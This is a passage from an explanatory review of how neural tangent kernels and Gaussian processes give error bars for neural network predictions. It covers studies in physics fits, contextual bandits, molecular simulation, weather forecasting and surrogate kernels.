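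Their networks had three layers of 32 GELU units and trained for 5,000 passes through the data. Each network's output was multiplied by x^α(1 − x)^β, a factor that forces the function to zero at both ends of the range. For the tangent kernel, Elmer and colleagues used a single network at three stages: before training, after 100 passes and after all 5,000. At each stage they defined a Gaussian process whose prior mean μ was the network's current output and whose kernel was the current Θ̂. Its posterior mean, given the measurements, is

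μ + Θ̂Wᵀ [WΘ̂Wᵀ + C]⁻¹ (y − Wμ)

This is the usual regression formula, with W converting function values into measurements.

Before training, the reconstruction fell far below the peak of the true function. After 100 passes it was much better, and the remaining 4,900 passes improved it only slightly.

To check the error bars, the researchers compared the errors with the covariance that each method predicted. Let e be the difference between the predicted measurements and their true, noise-free values. Let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvectors of the predicted covariance, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. The normalised bias is

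R = √[ (1/k) Σᵢ (vᵢ·e)² / λᵢ ]

where the sum covers the k leading eigenvectors, which together carry 99.9 per cent of the variance. Each term divides a squared error by its predicted variance, so R should be close to 1. If R is 2, the errors are typically twice as large as the error bars imply. The last column of the table gives the range that would contain R in 95 per cent of trials if the error bars were right, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.

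| Method | Normalised bias R | Directions k | Expected range of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK at initialisation | 9.51 | 4 | 0.35–1.67 |
| NTK after training | 0.67 | 19 | 0.68–1.31 |
| Gaussian process with the Gaussian kernel | 1.08 | 4 | 0.35–1.67 |
| Networks, each trained on its own noisy copy of the data | 0.74 | 7 | 0.49–1.51 |
| Networks all trained on the same data | 2.84 | 11 | 0.59–1.41 |

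The errors were nearly ten times as large as the initial kernel predicted, but about two thirds as large as the trained kernel predicted, so the trained kernel's error bars were too wide. The spread among networks trained on the same data understated the error because it leaves out the label noise they share. Giving each network its own noisy copy of the data largely corrects this.

The measure also accounts for correlations between the predicted errors. When Elmer and colleagues ignored these correlations and used only the width of each error bar, R for the Gaussian kernel fell from 1.08 to 0.38, while R for the trained NTK stayed at 0.67. A plot of error bars alone can therefore make two methods look more or less alike than they are.

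The test easily rules out the initial kernel, but it cannot rank the methods with values near 1. With only four directions, even an R of 0.4 or 1.6 would be unremarkable. The comparison also uses a single draw of the noise, and the researchers found that another draw visibly changed some reconstructions. The tangent-kernel results come from a single network, so they do not capture variation between initialisations. The trained kernel's predictions were no better than those of a standard Gaussian process. Among the main methods compared, the Gaussian kernel gave the reconstruction closest to the truth.

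The networks used GELU, so the good result may not carry over to ReLU. Qadeer and colleagues found that kernels taken from trained ReLU networks make partly step-like predictions.

### What changed between the initial and trained kernels

Elmer and colleagues conclude that the kernel should be computed from the trained weights. Their comparison supports this as practical advice, but it does not show that the better kernel fixed the error bars, because training also changed the prior mean from a random function to one that already fitted the measurements. A cleaner experiment would combine the trained network's output with the initial kernel, and the initial network's output with the trained kernel.

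The overall size of the kernel also matters. Elmer and colleagues fixed the prior variance of every parameter's displacement at 1 at all three stages. If the initial kernel was too small along important directions, the Gaussian process would have been too confident in its poor prior mean and corrected it too little. The eigenvalue growth that Chiefa and colleagues observed makes this plausible, although their networks had a different design. The standard Gaussian processes had an advantage because the researchers inferred their scale and length scale from the data. Tuning a single scale factor for the initial NTK would have shown how much of its failure came from the kernel's size rather than its shape.

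### Outside the range of the data

Elmer and colleagues also tested the reconstructions on simulated data from HERA, an electron–proton collider whose measurements extend well below x = 0.07. They replaced one component of the HERA prediction with each method's reconstruction and measured how much worse the chi-squared per data point was than with the true function. They expressed the difference in units of the standard deviation expected from noise in that chi-squared.

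On a dataset of 159 electron-beam measurements, the initial kernel worsened the fit by 4.97 units, the networks trained on noisy copies of the data by 0.90, and the trained kernel by 0.54. The Gaussian kernel left it almost unchanged, at −0.02. Adding each method's own uncertainty to the noise covariance reduced the initial kernel's figure only to 2.42.

The methods differed little on a second dataset of 254 positron-beam measurements. Even the initial kernel worsened the fit by only 0.22 units, because the reconstructed function contributes little to what HERA measures. The initial kernel's predictions were off by several per cent at x above 0.07, where it had training data. The five-unit failure is therefore partly due to a poor fit to the training data, and is weaker evidence about extrapolation than it seems.

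Below x = 0.07, the results depended heavily on the factor x^α(1 − x)^β. In network ensembles, changing α from 1 to 0.5 made little difference where there were data but substantially changed both the prediction and the error bars elsewhere. In the Gaussian processes, the same factor shrinks the error bars to zero as x approaches 0, and they missed the true function there. The trained NTK's error bars in this region narrowed between 100 and 5,000 passes without any new data. Their width therefore depends on the stopping time and the assumed factor as well as the data.

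### Setting the scale of the error bars

One way to choose a kernel's scale is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the Gaussian process assigns to the training labels before it has fitted them. Suppose the prior covariance is sΘ, where s is an unknown scale, and the labels are noiseless. Setting the derivative of the log-probability to zero gives

s = yᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y / n

In the earlier example with two orthogonal training points labelled 1 and 0, the scale is 1.026/2 = 0.513. It reduces the posterior variance at the midpoint from 0.287 to 0.147 and leaves the mean at 0.555. Unlike the original variance formula, the scale depends on the labels, so doubling them all would quadruple the variance.

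Wenger and colleagues compared ways of setting the scale in contextual bandits. In these problems a program sees a description of a situation, chooses one of several actions and learns the reward for that action only. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. A network predicts the reward of each action, and a common rule picks the action with the highest value of

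prediction + γ × standard deviation

A large γ favours actions with uncertain rewards, which helps exploration. The standard deviations came from a linearised Laplace approximation around the trained weights, with a further approximation to the Fisher matrix to save computation.

Researchers had derived a formula for γ from the theory of the kernel regime, which guarantees low regret if the network is wide enough, but they used a constant γ in their own experiments. Wenger and colleagues found that, for a network with three layers, the formula made γ so large that the program almost only explored. On six benchmark problems built from classification datasets with 2 to 26 classes, the theoretical γ gave higher regret than every method except random choice, which was often only slightly worse. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 units made no visible difference, and neither did switching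 from the standard to the NTK parametrisation on the one dataset where they tried it.

A constant γ of 0.01 gave the lowest regret, but finding it required trying several values on the task itself, which defeats the purpose when every mistake adds to the regret. Fixing γ at 1 and choosing the prior variance by marginal likelihood gave almost the same regret without a search. This worked whether the researchers tuned the variance during or after training.

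The theory-based method and the methods that beat it all used error bars from the trained network, so the failure comes from the multiplier, which is a worst-case bound, and not from the trained kernel. The best constant, γ = 0.01, was also the smallest one tested. At that value the program almost always picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so these benchmarks may need little exploration. The results show that a sensible scale avoids a serious mistake, but they are weak evidence that the error bars identified the right actions to explore.

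### Choosing which molecules to simulate next

Chemistry provided a harder test of the kernel's error bars. A neural interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, and the derivatives of the energy give the forces. Each training label requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation, so chemists want to label only the most informative configurations. They often train several networks and label the configurations on which the predictions differ.

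Ananth and Yue (2026), in *AdaptNTK*, replaced the ensemble with the tangent kernel of one trained network. Their features are the derivatives of the predicted energy with respect to the weights, compressed by random projection. The uncertainty of a configuration x is the NTK posterior variance U(x) with noise variance λ, computed in its parameter form. Because U(x) does not depend on the labels when the features are fixed, they can update it as soon as they select a configuration z, before running the quantum calculation:

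new U(x) = U(x) − c² / (λ + U(z))

where c is the posterior covariance between x and z. Suppose two nearly identical configurations both have U = 1, with c = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. Selecting one lowers the other's uncertainty to 1 − 0.81/1.1 = 0.26. A method that ranks all candidates once would probably select both and learn little from the second.

On held-out configurations of small molecules, the rank correlation between the kernel's uncertainty and the error in the forces was 0.68. An ensemble of three networks reached 0.64, and three other single-network methods reached 0.46 or less. The kernel and the ensemble were equally useful for deciding which predictions to discard.

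Here too, error bars can have the right scale but rank the errors poorly. Random dropout, which switches off units at random and measures how much the predictions vary, had the lowest calibration error after rescaling, but the rank correlation between its error bars and the actual errors was only 0.35. Rescaling can correct the average size of the error bars, but it cannot change which molecules get the larger ones.

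Ananth and Yue then let each method choose 1,000 training configurations, in batches of 50, from a dataset that includes chemical reactions. The kernel method reached a force error of about 4 kcal/mol/Å with roughly 450 configurations, whereas the ensemble needed close to 1,000. With 1,000 configurations, the kernel method's error was about 1.2, or about 3 without the updates within each batch, still below the ensemble's error of about 4, so much of the advantage came from avoiding redundant choices. One full run of the kernel method took 2,423 seconds, compared with 6,225 for the ensemble.

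The network predicts the forces, so the kernel only has to give a reasonable measure of how unfamiliar a configuration is, which is an easier task for a trained kernel. The comparison included only a small ensemble and no dedicated method for selecting diverse configurations, so part of the gain might be available without a tangent kernel. All the molecules were in the gas phase, and the researchers left liquids and solids to later work.

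### Error bars for weather forecasts

Training several copies of a large weather model is often too expensive, so error bars from a single trained model are attractive. In *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels*, Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez (2026) built such error bars for four existing models using the last-layer kernel. They conditioned the Gaussian process on a calibration set drawn from 100 dates in 2021 that preceded floods, storms and other disasters, rather than on the decades of data that had trained the models. The variance therefore measures how much a new situation differs from those dates, using features the model had already learned.

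The raw error bars were far too narrow. In one typical case, intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of the true values contained only about half. Miñoza and colleagues multiplied the standard deviations by a constant for each variable and forecast time, chosen to reach 90 per cent coverage. After this rescaling, coverage for temperature was between 89 and 91 per cent for all four models. This mostly shows that the rescaling worked, since the right multiplier can bring almost any positive error bars to the target on average.

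Conformal prediction is a more informative comparison. It uses a quantile of past errors to give every forecast of a variable the same interval width. For a 24-hour temperature forecast from one model, the kernel's mean standard deviation was 1.98 kelvin, against 2.86 for the conformal method, and other temperature and pressure forecasts showed similar gaps of about a third. But the researchers split the 100 dates 80/20 for the conformal method, so its coverage was uncertain, ranging from 80 to 100 per cent. When coverage was 100 per cent, the intervals were wider than necessary, which exaggerates the kernel's advantage.

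Keeping the directions in which the features vary most gave the narrowest kernel intervals, which were also the least responsive to the weather. A decomposition that looks for statistically independent components gave intervals that widened for some severe storms but were wider on average. For the best of the four models, the rank correlation between these error bars and the actual errors was 0.25 to 0.33, and it was weaker for the others. One model's error bars were numerically unstable.

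Miñoza and colleagues also describe how the variance can collapse. In a model whose features vary along only a few directions, 100 components explained 92 per cent of the prior variance, so little variance was left to distinguish a cyclone from an ordinary day. Ten or fewer components explained less than 15 per cent. The number of components is therefore another setting that changes the error bars even when the model and data stay the same.

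### Learning a kernel from the network's outputs

A Gaussian process surrogate does not need a kernel derived from gradients at all. Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, treat the network as a black box and fit a kernel to its behaviour in three steps:

1. They train many networks of the same design, from different initial weights and on one or more datasets.
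2. They record each trained network's predictions at inputs held out of training.
3. They choose the kernel's adjustable constants to maximise the marginal likelihood of all these predictions together.

In the third step, the network's predictions replace the labels, so the resulting kernel describes what this kind of network tends to produce. A kernel built from networks trained on several related datasets can also give some information about a network before it is trained on a new dataset, which a tangent kernel from a single trained network cannot do. But it is only as general as the collection of datasets, and building it requires training all the networks.

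The learned kernels reproduced the known tendency of ReLU networks to learn low frequencies first. Li and colleagues trained 20 networks, each with six hidden layers, on sums of sine waves, and fitted a kernel to their predictions at several points in training. Early kernels contained only low frequencies, and later ones also contained high frequencies. The tangent kernel's eigenvalues would suggest the same order, but fitting kernels to the networks' predictions shows it without assuming that the kernel regime holds.

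A Gaussian process can also calculate how its prediction at a training point would change if that point were left out, using a matrix inverse it has already computed. A neural network must be retrained once for every point. Li and colleagues compared the two methods for ReLU networks that received sines and cosines of the input instead of the raw input. The Gaussian process's predictions at the most influential points were consistent with those of the retrained networks, but it tended to exaggerate the influence of points at the edge of the data.

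The researchers also used fitted kernels to predict overfitting. They fitted one kernel to the training data and another to the networks' predictions on validation inputs. Each kernel had a length scale for every input feature, which measures how quickly the function changes along that feature. Networks whose length scales matched those of the data tended to have a smaller gap between test and training error. This relationship held on five of seven regression datasets when the researchers varied the activation, depth, width and learning rate. On one of the other two, networks with tanh activations accounted for the opposite trend, possibly because the chosen kernel describes them poorly.

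The choice of kernel family limits what the surrogate can reproduce. Untrained ReLU networks often produce functions with a sharp corner, but the kernel used in that experiment generates only smooth functions. Samples from the fitted process captured the rise and fall on either side of the corner and missed the corner. The kernel also depends only on the distance between inputs, so it cannot reproduce the growth of a ReLU network's output far from the origin. Li and colleagues studied only regression with small feed-forward networks. Larger problems would need approximations to the kernel matrix and many more training runs.
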